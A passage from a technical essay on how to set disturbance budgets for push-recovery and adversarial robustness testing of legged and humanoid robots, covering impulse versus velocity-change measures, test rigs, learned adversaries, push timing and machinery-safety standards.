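| Liu, training | G1, simulated, 35 kg | 50–200 N | 1–4 | 0.03–0.11 |
| Liu, test | G1, simulated, 35 kg | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | 5–30 | 0.14–0.86 |
| Lee and colleagues, main test | G1, simulated, 33 kg | 3.0 m/s | 99 | 3.0 |
| Roux and colleagues | Bolt, real | 4% of weight × 1 s | 0.39 per kg | 0.39 |
| McCrory and colleagues, simulation | Alex, about 75–80 kg | 15.6–42.3 N·s | 15.6–42.3 | about 0.2–0.55 |
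| McCrory and colleagues, hardware | Alex, real | pushes by hand | unknown | unknown |

The largest Δv in the table is about a hundred times the smallest. Even the two tests on the same robot model don't overlap. Liu stops at 30 N·s, and the sweep by Lee and colleagues begins at 1.5 m/s, or 49.5 N·s.

The weakest controller in that sweep still recovered more than 80% of the time at 1.5 m/s, while Liu's recovered 68% of the time at 0.86 m/s. Liu's controller may be worse, but the pushes also differ, because Liu applies a force to the torso while Lee and colleagues change the velocity of the base directly, without any twist. If the joints keep their speeds during the change, the planted foot also starts to move at 1.5 m/s, which a push to the chest could not cause. The tilt limits also differ slightly, at 45° for Liu and about 53° for Lee and colleagues.

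Roux and colleagues pushed Bolt, a small two-legged robot with point feet and no arms, more than 300 times with a force-measuring stick, increasing the force until it fell. They report impulse as a percentage of weight times seconds, which can be converted to a change of speed without knowing the robot's mass. Weight is mass times g, so 4% of weight for one second gives a Δv of 0.04 × 9.81, or 0.39 m/s. The push need not have lasted one second, because 40% of weight for a tenth of a second gives the same Δv.

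They compare this to a 2.8 kg ball striking a 70 kg person over one second, which would deliver an impulse of 27.5 N·s. A 2.8 kg ball that stops on contact would have to arrive at 9.8 m/s to deliver that impulse, so the ball's mass alone is a poor measure of the push.

McCrory and colleagues simulated pushes to the pelvis of Alex, a humanoid that can brace itself against a wall with its hands, and searched for the largest impulse the robot could withstand. Bracing with their planner raised the limit from 15.6 to 29.4 N·s for standing and from 17.7 to 42.3 N·s for sideways walking. The masses in the table come from their finding that an impulse of 4 N·s moves Alex's capture point by 1.6 cm, which implies a robot of roughly 75 to 80 kg.

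The experimenters pushed the real Alex by hand and could not measure the force. As a stand-in, they used the slope of the capture-point error at the moment of the push, which differed by less than 5% between the two planners they were comparing. In the pendulum model, this slope starts at F/(mω), so it depends on the force per kilogram but not on the duration. That is enough to show that both planners faced similar pushes, but not for another laboratory to work out how hard to push. The hand pushes that Lee and colleagues gave a real G1, which they present only as a demonstration, don't provide that information either.

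### A small robot and a large one

Size complicates the comparison further. For example, a 15 kg quadruped might have its centre of mass 0.3 m up and 0.4 m between its front and hind feet, while a 70 kg humanoid might have its centre of mass 0.95 m up and feet 0.22 m long. Suppose both are standing still, with their weight over the middle of the base, when they are pushed from behind. Each has to step once the capture point passes the edge of its feet, which happens when Δv exceeds ω times half the length of the base. This threshold is 1.14 m/s for the quadruped and 0.35 m/s for the humanoid.

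Now give both robots the "same" short push under three rules:

| Rule | Quadruped's Δv | Humanoid's Δv | Which robot has to step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal impulse, 20 N·s | 1.33 m/s | 0.29 m/s | quadruped |
| Equal Δv, 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | humanoid |
| Equal share of weight, 20% for 0.1 s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | neither |

The third rule, which limits force to a share of body weight, also limits Δv once the duration is fixed, because Δv equals that share times g times the duration. A push of 20% of body weight for 0.2 s would make the humanoid step. If the durations differ between robots, equal shares of weight give different Δv, and the ranking can change again.

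Monteleone and colleagues scale their results to a medium-sized human. They scale force by the mass ratio times the base-width ratio, divided by the ratio of centre-of-mass heights, a rule derived from the force needed to tip a rigid block over its edge. By that measure, tipping the quadruped takes 98 N, while tipping the humanoid takes only 80 N because it is tall and narrow. However, the humanoid can take a larger impulse, reaching its limit at 25 N·s compared with 17 N·s for the quadruped. In the pendulum model, the impulse limit is inversely proportional to the square root of height, while the force limit is inversely proportional to height.

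A scaling rule can make a benchmark fair, but it can't be used to predict what will hit the robot. If an 80 kg person walks into each robot at 1 m/s, and person and robot then move on together, both the impulse and the Δv differ between the robots. The collision formula gives 12.6 N·s and 0.84 m/s for the quadruped, and 37.3 N·s and 0.53 m/s for the humanoid. The quadruped stays in place, but the humanoid has to take a step.

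A 500 g ball that hits at 10 m/s and doesn't bounce gives both robots nearly the same impulse, 4.8 and 5.0 N·s. In general, a striker much lighter than the robots gives them nearly equal impulses, and one much heavier gives them nearly equal changes of speed. A person's mass falls between these extremes, so neither approximation works for people.

For a safety test, the budget should therefore specify the striker's mass and speed, and the tester should calculate the resulting impulse for each robot. This calculation treats a person as a loose block and ignores that people bend, stop themselves and push with their arms. Measured impulses would be better where they exist.

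### Height and place of contact

A push that lands at a distance d from the centre of mass gives the robot angular momentum, J × d, which Δv does not measure. For example, if a 35 kg robot 1.27 m tall were a free uniform rod, a push of 15 N·s landing 0.3 m above its centre of mass would start it rotating at about 55° per second. The same push at the centre of mass would cause no rotation, but Δv is 0.43 m/s in both cases.

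Similarly, a push to one side of the midline turns the robot about its vertical axis. The direction of the push also matters, as Bolt withstood larger pushes from the back and sides than from the front and most diagonals.

A fixed height above the floor is a poor way to specify the contact point for robots of different sizes. The 99.2 cm used for Digit would be more than three-quarters of the way up a G1 and above most quadrupeds. The RoboCup rule of striking at the centre of mass adapts to the robot's size, but it removes the rotation that makes high pushes hard to withstand. Monteleone and colleagues aim frontal hits at the middle of the chest, as close as possible to the centre of mass, and side hits at the shoulder or hip, where they expect accidental collisions. A budget for robots used around people should probably include hits to the shoulder.

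### Rigs that fix the load

Several groups have tried to replace pushes by hand with pushes by machine. In July 2023, ASTM (2023), a body that publishes technical standards, announced a proposed test of how well legged robots withstand disturbances. The test, WK86916, is meant to measure whether a robot can keep walking without falling, so that it is safe enough to work near people. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) gives 22 June 2023 as the starting date and lists Bowen Weng, the first author of the Digit study, as the technical contact.

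The proposed standard still appears to be a draft more than three years later. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* listed no active standards and only this proposal. In August 2026, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) still described the standard as under development.

Chen and Weng used results from a trial of the draft test on a Unitree Go2, a quadruped of about 15 kg, running the manufacturer's software. The striker was a 500 g steel ball, 50 mm across, on a pendulum. They recorded how far the robot had shifted and turned once it had settled. They wanted a tighter confidence interval around the average error from a small number of real trials.

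This load is much milder than the one on Digit. A ball dropped from 1 m arrives at 4.4 m/s with a momentum of 2.2 kg·m/s. It would change the speed of a 15 kg robot by 0.14 to 0.29 m/s, depending on how much it bounces. To change the robot's speed by 0.43 m/s without bouncing, the ball would have to drop about 9 m. The test seems better suited to comparing how firmly robots hold their position than to finding out what knocks them over.

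The rig that Monteleone and colleagues built covers more kinds of push. They first proposed it in *Dysturbance* (2020), with a pendulum modelled on the Charpy machine, which breaks metal samples to measure toughness. The later version has a motor, a clutch that protects the motor during impacts, and a brake. Its operators can change the pendulum's length, mass and height to suit the robot, and they follow five protocols:

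1. The pendulum swings freely and hits the robot once.
2. It rocks the robot back and forth over a set distance.
3. It pushes with a force that rises and falls in a set range.
4. It moves slowly forward, at 1.5 cm/s in the trial.
5. It pushes with a slowly growing force, by 1 N every second.

The only robot in the 2023 trial was Alter-Ego, a humanoid upper body on two wheels. It went through 1,120 runs, ten for each set of conditions, in about four days. In the single-impact tests, the measured values typically varied by about 0.37 N·s between runs, so the rig has good repeatability. The two slow protocols never toppled the robot because it rolled away from the push. Those results don't apply to legged robots, which would have to step.

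Protocols 2 and 3 produced opposite results. Fast rocking was more dangerous than slow rocking when the rig set the distance, but less dangerous when it set the force. This is mostly because moving the contact point over the same distance more often requires higher speeds, while applying the same force in shorter cycles delivers less impulse per cycle. An adversary with a cap on distance would therefore learn to shake the robot quickly, and one with a cap on force would learn to push slowly.

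### A repeatable load is not a pass level

These machines control how hard the robot is hit. Setting a pass level requires two more numbers, which a more precise pendulum can't provide: how often the robot will meet hits of that size in use, and how many falls are acceptable.

The Digit study compares TM's result with an Olympic boxer's punch, which has almost the same momentum. It suggests that such comparisons could help to decide "how safe is safe enough". The comparison gives a sense of the size of the hit, but such punches are unlikely in a warehouse, and a robot that can take one may still fall when a worker backs into it with a trolley.

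Monteleone and colleagues propose a datasheet for each robot, with charts of the conditions under which it stays upright. On the charts for Alter-Ego, a blue dot means no falls, a green dot means falls in fewer than 30% of runs, and a red dot means more. The 30% threshold makes the charts easier to read, but it would be too lenient as a safety limit. A robot that fell in two of ten runs at a given impulse would get a green dot, yet if people bumped into it that hard once a day, it would fall more than once a week on average.

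## Timing, combinations and what the adversary may know

In the 2024 ANYmal study by Shi and colleagues, the learned adversary caused failures that the standard push tests did not, probably because it could choose the timing and direction of its pushes within the 100 N cap.

Those tests used a minimal controller, chosen as a teaching example. The same researchers then attacked a much stronger controller with much weaker disturbances. This second experiment is more useful for deciding what else a budget has to limit.

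### No single disturbance, but any two

The second controller also ran on ANYmal. It combines the robot's balance and joint readings with a scan of the ground, and it helped Team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. Shi and colleagues note that it rarely fails in real use. Their adversary could interfere with it in three ways:

| Disturbance | Largest size | Largest change per control step (0.02 s) |
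|---|---|---|
| Hostile velocity command | 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis, 0.5 rad/s turning | 0.05 m/s, 0.05 rad/s |
| Error in measured orientation | 3° about each axis | 0.3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N |

The last column follows from a rate limit of a tenth of the maximum per step, so a disturbance needs 0.2 s to grow from zero to full size and 0.4 s to swing from one extreme to the other.

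All three are small. A force of 15 N is the weight of a 1.5 kg bag. With an orientation error of 3°, a centre of mass half a metre up appears 2.6 cm from its true position.

The researchers trained adversaries on each of the three kinds of disturbance alone and on every combination. No single kind made the robot fall, but every pair did, and so did all three together. A tester who checked only one kind at a time, at these sizes, would have passed the controller.

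A likely explanation is that the disturbances all reduce the same margin of balance. A sideways command moves the body towards the edge of its support, and a false orientation reading makes the controller correct for a lean that isn't there. The result depends on the disturbance ranges, though, because a large enough force on the feet would presumably topple the robot alone.

On the real robot, the researchers used only commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. With errors of up to 3° the robot lost its balance, and with errors of up to 2° it stayed up. The simulation gave the same results. (In the hardware runs, an early stop cut in before the robot reached the ground.)

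The 2° result is weaker evidence than the 3° one because the researchers tested 2° by scaling down the orientation errors of an attack learned at 3°. An adversary trained with a 2° cap might have found a different sequence that worked.

A 3° error is plausible in size. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own orientation estimate with motion-capture data on a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3°. But the adversary also chose the direction of the error at every step and matched it to the commands. The experiment shows that such a fall is possible, but nobody has measured how often errors match the commands this way by accident.

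The researchers fixed the weakness by retraining the controller with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and it followed its commands about as well as before. In simulation, hostile commands and orientation errors within the same ranges also toppled a Unitree A1 quadruped whose controller plans its movements from a physical model instead of using a neural network.

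*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025, also titled *Keep on Going*) later found a similar gap on a simulated G1 humanoid. Random disturbances and a learned adversary had the same ranges for errors in the sensor readings, terrain map, motor commands, joint stiffness and torques. Controllers trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the adversary. After training against the adversary, the success rate under attack was 95.7%.

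Training against an adversary sometimes helps less than this. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a more accurate model of the leg linkages raised a biped's average time to fall under an external force from 4.77 to 8.48 seconds, and adding adversarial training raised it to 9.71 seconds.

### Why an adversary flips between extremes

Without further limits, the adversary trained by Shi and colleagues jumped between the largest positive and largest negative disturbances, a pattern known as bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains why it arises.

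Let a be the disturbance, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At any moment, a slightly larger a improves or worsens the adversary's prospects at some rate s. For a push, the total effect is roughly s × a, because acceleration is proportional to force. The adversary picks the a that maximises this effect minus whatever the disturbance costs:

| Cost of the disturbance | Best choice of a |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if s is positive, −1 if s is negative |
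| c × \|a\| | 0 if \|s\| is below c, otherwise full size |
| c × a² | s/(2c), up to full size |

With no penalty, the effect is linear in a, so it is greatest at one end of the allowed interval. The adversary's best push is therefore full-size even when the advantage is tiny, and it reverses when the robot sways and s changes sign. This argument holds less strictly for sensor errors, because readings pass through the controller's neural network and an error's effect need not be proportional to its size.

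Seyde and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks that controlled simulated walkers and quadrupeds. The networks could output any torque within a range, but mostly output the minimum or maximum.

Some of these reversals are physically unrealistic, since someone leaning on a robot with 100 N cannot be pulling it with 100 N a fiftieth of a second later. The orientation errors that Shi and colleagues recorded did not keep changing sign either, so the team constrained its adversary in two ways.

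Two measures limited how abruptly the attack could change. The first was a penalty during training on large weights in the adversary's network. A measure of the largest weights in each layer, multiplied across layers, gives an upper bound on how sharply the network's output can respond to a change in its input (its Lipschitz constant), so keeping this product small makes the attack smoother. The second was the rate limit, which capped the change per step at a tenth of the maximum.

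The rate limit is much better than the weight penalty for a published budget. The weight penalty ties the disturbance to the robot's readings, so when a foot lands and the readings jump, the disturbance may jump too. Because it is only a penalty, it also doesn't guarantee any particular smoothness. The rate limit holds at every step, and another laboratory can reproduce it from a single number.

Smoothness did not save the robot. In simulation, the smooth attacks made it fall just as the jerky ones did.

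A smoothness limit can even seem to make an adversary stronger. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, put two limits on a disturbance p, one on its size and one on its change from each step to the next:

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ δ

If δ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect, since two disturbances of size ε cannot differ by more than that. Liang and colleagues usually set δ to ε/5, but they also varied it in attacks on the sensor readings of an existing controller designed to be robust. The attacks did the most damage at a moderate δ of 0.02, and less as δ increased or when it was close to zero. The suggested reason is that steady pressure in one direction is harder to resist than alternating pressure.

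This may be true, but an adversary without the rate limit could also have applied steady pressure. Tightening the limit, like lowering a cap on force, only reduces the attacks available, so any gain must come from an easier search.

*TCRL* (2026) made the allowed change depend on the size of the previous disturbance, so an attack can build up over time. That might suit a rising wind, but it is a poor description of a shove, which starts abruptly.

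The limit of a tenth per step also fits shoves badly. With a cap of 100 N, a trunk push lasting five control steps could reach only 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 N. Its impulse would be 1.8 N·s, whereas a 100 N bump lasting the same 0.1 s delivers 10 N·s, so the rule would implicitly exclude collisions from the budget.

Rate limits therefore seem best reserved for disturbances that change gradually, such as drift in the orientation estimate, a shifting load or a person leaning on the robot. The budget can treat collisions as separate events, each with its own impulse and duration, and with a minimum gap between them.

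### Hard limits and soft penalties

A budget can limit the size of disturbances or penalize the adversary for using them. Zhang and colleagues do both. They set a hard limit on the size of each disturbance and a soft penalty on the number of disturbances, subtracting λ from the adversary's reward for every step in which it attacks.

A fixed penalty per attack makes attacks rarer but not weaker. The penalty λ is the same for large and small disturbances, so the adversary has no incentive to make an attack smaller. The result resembles the second row of the cost table, with no disturbance followed by a burst at full size. Zhang and colleagues adopted the weight penalty from the ANYmal study to smooth the attacks.

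The penalty on attacks worked well for training. The adversary left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked when the robot was about to climb a flight of stairs. As λ rose from 0.001 to 10, the adversary attacked less often. The controller trained against these attacks performed better as λ rose to about 0.1, then worse, because the attacks had become too rare for it to learn much from them. Training against an adversary that attacked at every step made the controller too cautious in ordinary walking.

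In a test, the same flexibility is a problem. Suppose the adversary gains 20 points for a fall and loses 1 point for each step it attacks. It will attack for up to 20 steps if a fall is certain, but for only up to 10 if the chance of a fall is 50%. A controller that would certainly fall after 25 attacked steps looks safe, because the adversary would lose more points than it gained. Another laboratory that uses the same λ but gives 40 points for a fall would report that this controller fails.

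Soft penalties do have one advantage in testing, because penalising the size of a disturbance favours the mildest attack that works, and the size of that attack is a useful measure of the controller's robustness. A hard limit doesn't reward the adversary for staying well below it, so the attacks it finds may be far larger than necessary.

Shi and colleagues measured this with hard limits. They trained an adversary on many force caps and included the current cap among its inputs. They lowered the cap until the robot stayed up, and repeated this on several kinds of terrain. The method gives a threshold for each controller, although the true threshold may be lower if the adversary missed a better attack.

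A tester can combine the two approaches by searching with a penalty, then checking every fall against a fixed set of hard limits and throwing out any caused by a disturbance that exceeds them. The pass or fail result then depends on the hard limits, and λ affects only how well the search works.

### Two rare things at once

If each disturbance has its own limit, the adversary can apply all of them at full size at once. Whether this is fair depends on how the disturbances are related.

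Suppose that a strong shove and a large orientation error each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any second of operation. Each then occurs 3.6 times an hour on average. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so they would occur together about once in 278 hours.

Suppose instead that a shove causes a large orientation error three times in ten. The chance of both is 0.001 × 0.3, or 300 in a million, and the pair occurs about once an hour. Each disturbance is still as rare as before, so we could not distinguish the two cases using records that count shoves and errors separately.

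The numbers are invented, but Shi and colleagues note that orientation errors tend to grow when something pushes the robot or when the ground is uneven or slippery. A single cause, such as a wet floor, can therefore produce two disturbances at once, making a foot slide and spoiling the orientation estimate.

The real ANYmal fell under a combination of a 0.5 m/s walking command and a 3° error. The command is routine, so only the error and the way the two varied together were rare.

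One way to put this into a budget is a joint limit. Let x and y be two disturbances, each as a fraction of its own cap. Separate caps allow any point in a square, including the corner where both equal 1. For independent disturbances that follow a bell curve, the combinations that are equally likely lie on a circle, which suggests the limit

x² + y² ≤ 1

If the adversary uses both equally, each can reach 71% of its cap. In the ANYmal experiment, that would mean an error of 2.1° with a command of 0.35 m/s.

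For disturbances with a correlation ρ, the circle stretches towards the corner:

x² − 2ρxy + y² ≤ 1 − ρ²

Both can now reach √((1 + ρ)/2) of their caps at the same time, which is 95% when ρ is 0.8. At that correlation, separate caps are nearly right for a shove and the error it causes. Real shoves probably don't follow a bell curve, so these formulas give only a rough shape, but they are better than assuming that every coincidence is possible or that none is.

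Until someone has measured how disturbances occur together, a tester could sort pairs of disturbances by cause. If one can cause the other, or the same event can cause both, the adversary should be able to apply both at full size. Otherwise, a limit on their combined size is fairer.

Disturbances can also combine in sequence. In *Hold Before You Step* (2026), a humanoid subjected to pushes of 50–80 N recovered in 50 of 56 runs with a single push (89%), but in only 15 of 24 with successive pushes (63%).

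Some drop in the recovery rate is inevitable, because every extra push is another chance to fall. With two pushes per run, and the second no harder to survive than the first, the expected recovery rate is 0.89², or about 19 runs in 24. If there were only two pushes, the shortfall suggests that the second came before the robot had fully recovered from the first, though 24 runs are too few to be sure.

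### What the adversary can see, and how fast it can act

Studies differ widely in how much information they give the adversary. On the ANYmal, the adversary received the same readings as the controller. On the G1, Zhang and colleagues also gave the adversary information available only in simulation, such as the robot's exact velocity and the properties of its surroundings.

An adversary with more information can attack in different ways. When the adversary in the ANYmal study received the scan of the ground, it learned to steer the robot to the edge of a staircase and turn it to a bad angle before making it fall. On flat ground it attacked directly. A budget that includes stairs is therefore harsher on the robot if the adversary can detect them.

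In the contest with 100 human volunteers, Shi and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by withholding the joint readings from the machine adversary and limiting it to five decisions a second. It still made the robot fall after only about seven decisions on average.

Even with the 5 Hz limit, the machine had an advantage over the volunteers because it reacted without delay. It set a new force every 0.2 s using the robot's state at that instant, whereas a person acts on what they saw a moment earlier. To imitate human reaction time, a tester would have to add a delay, so that the force at time t depends on the robot's state at, say, t − 0.25 s.

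The volunteers' low success rate is also weak evidence about shoves in real life. With 3 successes in 100, the true rate for similar people could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The volunteers used an unfamiliar joystick and could feel nothing through it. More importantly, they could push with at most 100 N, and someone trying to knock over a robot can push harder than that.

The machine caused more violent falls than the three volunteers did, with the robot rolling at 5.0 rad/s compared with 1.5 to 2.8 rad/s. This may be partly because the machine was rewarded during training for shaking the robot.

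How much the adversary should know depends on what it represents. An adversary that represents a person in a corridor should see roughly what a person can see and react no faster than a person would, while one that represents someone who has broken into the robot's software may need access to every sensor reading without delay.

If adversarial testing is meant to find accidents, it makes little sense to limit what the adversary knows. The location of a wet patch is unrelated to the robot's stride, yet over thousands of hours the robot will sometimes step on one at the worst possible moment. Full knowledge helps the search find that moment quickly, and slowing the adversary would only make the search worse. The budget should instead directly limit how unlikely a sequence of disturbances can be, by restricting their number and combinations.

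The size of push a robot can withstand also depends on what its controller knows. Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, gave their controller the exact force of each push, which a real robot would have to estimate. In *Hold Before You Step*, the controller took 181 steps instead of 117 when its estimate of the disturbance was replaced with another standard one. Push limits from a fully informed controller are therefore probably too optimistic.

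### Picking the worst moment in a stride

Li and colleagues pushed the torso of a simulated G1 for 0.12 s while the robot walked at 0.1 m/s. They always pushed at the same moment and raised the force until something other than a foot touched the ground. The last two columns below assume a mass of 35 kg, which Liu gives for this robot.

| Direction of push | Largest force survived | Impulse | Δv |
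|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 245 N | 29.4 N·s | 0.84 m/s |
| Backwards | 205 N | 24.6 N·s | 0.70 m/s |
| Left to right | 175 N | 21.0 N·s | 0.60 m/s |
| Right to left | 80 N | 9.6 N·s | 0.27 m/s |

The two sideways limits differ by a factor of 2.2 because only one foot was on the ground. The paper says that the left foot was down and that the robot resisted better when pushed towards it, but the larger limit is for a push from left to right, which moves the body away from the left foot. Either the paper names the sides from a viewer's position, or its explanation is backwards. If the left foot was down, the robot could respond to a push to the right by stepping wide with its free right leg, while a push to the left would force it to cross its legs.

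If the robot and its controller are symmetrical, the strong and weak sides should swap half a stride later, whatever the reason for the difference. An adversary that can choose the moment would then need little more than 80 N from either side. A preset test from the left at the original moment would give 175 N.

Gu (2026), in *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, also varied the timing of the disturbance. In one set of simulations, Cassie received sudden diagonal velocity changes of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 m/s at different points in its step. It reliably recovered from the small changes. Failures under larger ones clustered in the part of the step, about a fifth of it, when the body was already moving quickly in the direction of the push.

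Gu then tested a newer controller with forces of 80 to 400 N, from 12 directions and at four points in the step, in 432 trials. The four points are a quarter of a step apart, so the tests could miss a weak spot a tenth of a step wide. A search over timing would be more likely to find it.

There is a good case for letting the adversary choose when to push, because accidental bumps can come at any point in a robot's stride. Suppose a robot receives ten hard bumps a day, from random directions and at random moments, and falls if a bump comes from the worst quarter of directions during the worst fifth of a step. One bump in 20 meets both conditions, so the robot falls every two days on average. At that rate, badly timed bumps are an ordinary part of regular use. Someone trying to topple the robot may do better than chance, because walking is rhythmic and easy to anticipate.

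The argument against testing at the worst moment is that it ignores how long the robot is vulnerable. Suppose controller F falls to pushes above 80 N, but only during 2% of its stride, while controller G falls to pushes above 90 N during half of its stride. With a cap of 85 N, F fails and G passes when the adversary picks the moment. But if people bump into both robots with 100 N at random moments, G falls 25 times as often. The researchers who struck Digit with a ram left the moment of impact to chance because of a related concern about fairness.

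Perfect timing is also far less plausible when it has to happen repeatedly. If each random bump has the same one-in-20 chance of meeting the bad conditions, three in a row would all do so once in 8,000 times. If an adversary lands ten perfectly timed pushes in ten seconds, random bumps would almost never reproduce that sequence.

On balance, the adversary should be free to choose when to apply a single push, and the tester should report the share of the stride in which that push causes a fall. For several pushes, the budget should set a minimum gap between them, and only tests of deliberate attacks should let the adversary time every push perfectly.

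Such tests are possible on hardware. Gu had the real Cassie robot walk on a treadmill mounted on a moving platform. The platform jolted the robot by 10 to 20 cm in 12 directions, at four chosen points in the step. The robot recovered every time except once, when it needed more room than the treadmill had.

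## What makes a disturbance plausible

Every cap on the size, timing or number of disturbances needs a value, and people usually justify that value by saying that disturbances within the cap are plausible. They use "plausible" in at least four ways, and the same push can be plausible in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings and four awkward cases

- A disturbance is physically possible if some person, object or fault could produce it.
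- It is likely at a given site if it happens there more often than some rate the tester has chosen, such as once a year.
- It is reasonably foreseeable if the maker could predict it from ordinary human behaviour, even without knowing how often it happens.
- It is survivable by a competent reference if some chosen comparison, such as a healthy adult of similar size, would stay upright.

The table applies these meanings to an average humanoid, which is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). The table's entries are rough judgements.

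| Disturbance | Possible? | Likely? | Foreseeable? | Would an adult stay upright? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20 kg child hangs on its arm | yes | in a shopping centre, but not in a closed factory | wherever children can reach it | usually |
| A drunk person kicks it | yes | outside a bar at night | yes, but a draft standard would leave it out | often |
| A forklift hits it at 2 m/s | yes | rarely, in a warehouse | in a warehouse | no |
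| Something pushes it with 10,000 N for 0.1 s | only from something like a car | not indoors | only near traffic | no |

A 20 kg child hanging 40 cm from the robot's midline moves the combined centre of mass about 9 cm sideways. This load is steady, so an impulse cap hardly describes it. An adult would lean the other way without thinking, but a controller trained only on brief shoves may have had no training with such a load.

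The last two rows are more similar than they look. If the forklift weighs three tonnes and the robot moves off with it, the impulse is 129 N·s and Δv is just under 2 m/s. If the contact lasts 0.02 s and the force follows half a sine wave, the force peaks at about 10,000 N. A constant 10,000 N for 0.1 s would deliver 1,000 N·s and send the robot off at 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

Physical possibility is too weak a condition to set a disturbance budget, because even being hit by a car is physically possible. It is still useful for excluding some disturbances, such as pushes that reverse direction at every control step.

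### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Machine-safety law relies mostly on foreseeability. ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), a general standard for designing safe machines, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has almost the same definition, but compares the use with the instructions instead of the designer's intention.

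The maker therefore still has to consider predictable misuse, even when the manual warns against it. For example, the warning "Do not lean on the robot" makes leaning a misuse, but people will predictably lean on it anyway.

Neither definition mentions frequency. Both texts have the maker first list the intended uses and foreseeable misuses, then identify the hazards, and only then estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. Foreseeability therefore determines which kinds of disturbance to include, but not how large they can be. For example, it is foreseeable that a visitor will shove the robot, but neither definition helps the maker choose between a limit of 20 N·s and one of 60 N·s.

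ISO 12100 offers some guidance on choosing the size of a disturbance. The manufacturer has to consider everyone the machine may foreseeably endanger, including visitors and children who know little about the hazard. Where specific information about the users is missing, the standard recommends general population data, such as body measurements. Data on human strength would be a natural extension. The standard also warns that a lack of past accidents is not evidence of low risk, which is relevant to humanoids because most have had little time to build up a safety record.

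The drunk person's kick is harder to classify because it is predictable but also deliberate and probably illegal. A note in the first draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the planned replacement for ISO 12100, places illegal misuse outside the risk assessment but recommends considering cyberattacks that could affect safety. Read literally, the note means that the maker should consider a hacker who topples the robot but can ignore a drunk person who kicks it over. The first draft went to a vote in December 2024, and a second went to a vote in October 2025.

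The European Union's regulation suggests the opposite. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. For most machines this brings software tampering to mind, but a legged robot's control system also keeps it standing, so a kick seems to fit the wording. Regulators may not share this interpretation. But the regulation is binding, whereas following a standard can at most create a presumption that a product complies with the regulation. A maker who left out kicks because of the draft note would therefore be taking a legal risk.

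The forklift's driver isn't using the robot, but the forklift still belongs in the assessment because the regulation's safety requirements also apply in "foreseeable abnormal situations".

The regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, but doesn't specify a force or impulse they must withstand. If a requirement can't be met with the current state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. Robots built specially for research and temporary laboratory use are exempt.

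According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the regulation. The regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, as a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms.

### Standards for robots that balance

ISO 13482, a more specific standard from 2014, covers personal care robots, and ISO (2020) describes how to test them. In the stability tests, the robot brakes, accelerates, turns on slopes, climbs steps and crosses gaps. Another test checks whether the robot endures a collision, but no heading in the document names a push test, which might have supplied the missing number.

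Makers choose the tests and their settings based on their own risk assessments, so two companies could test similar robots at very different levels and both follow the ISO document. When ISO published the methods, few laboratories had tried them, and no formal comparison between laboratories had taken place. A draft revision of the main standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers service robots outside industry and medicine.

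Industrial robots that balance have had no ISO safety standard of their own. According to a 2025 notice from the British trade body MTA, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots omits the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. The proposed remedy is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, and it includes misuse that the maker can reasonably foresee. It excludes robots that people ride or wear, and those whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator.

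In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was still at an early stage, as a committee draft open for consultation. ISO has not made the draft text public, and the published summary gives no push level. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would cover only some of the hard cases. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would cover the forklift but mostly not the child or the drunk passer-by. A push level chosen for factories would be a poor guide for testing robots meant for shopping centres.

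In a study from IEEE's humanoid study group, Prather and Keller call stability "the critical bottleneck", the area most urgently in need of performance measures and safety validation, and propose a roadmap for both. The group's non-binding recommendations would have ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. Under that division, ASTM's draft test WK86916 would specify how to hit the robot, and ISO would decide how hard a hit it has to survive.

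### Searching for the most likely fall

One way to avoid setting a fixed cap is adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to aircraft collision avoidance in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They note that a tester can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for us to avoid it, so it is more useful to ask which failures are likely.

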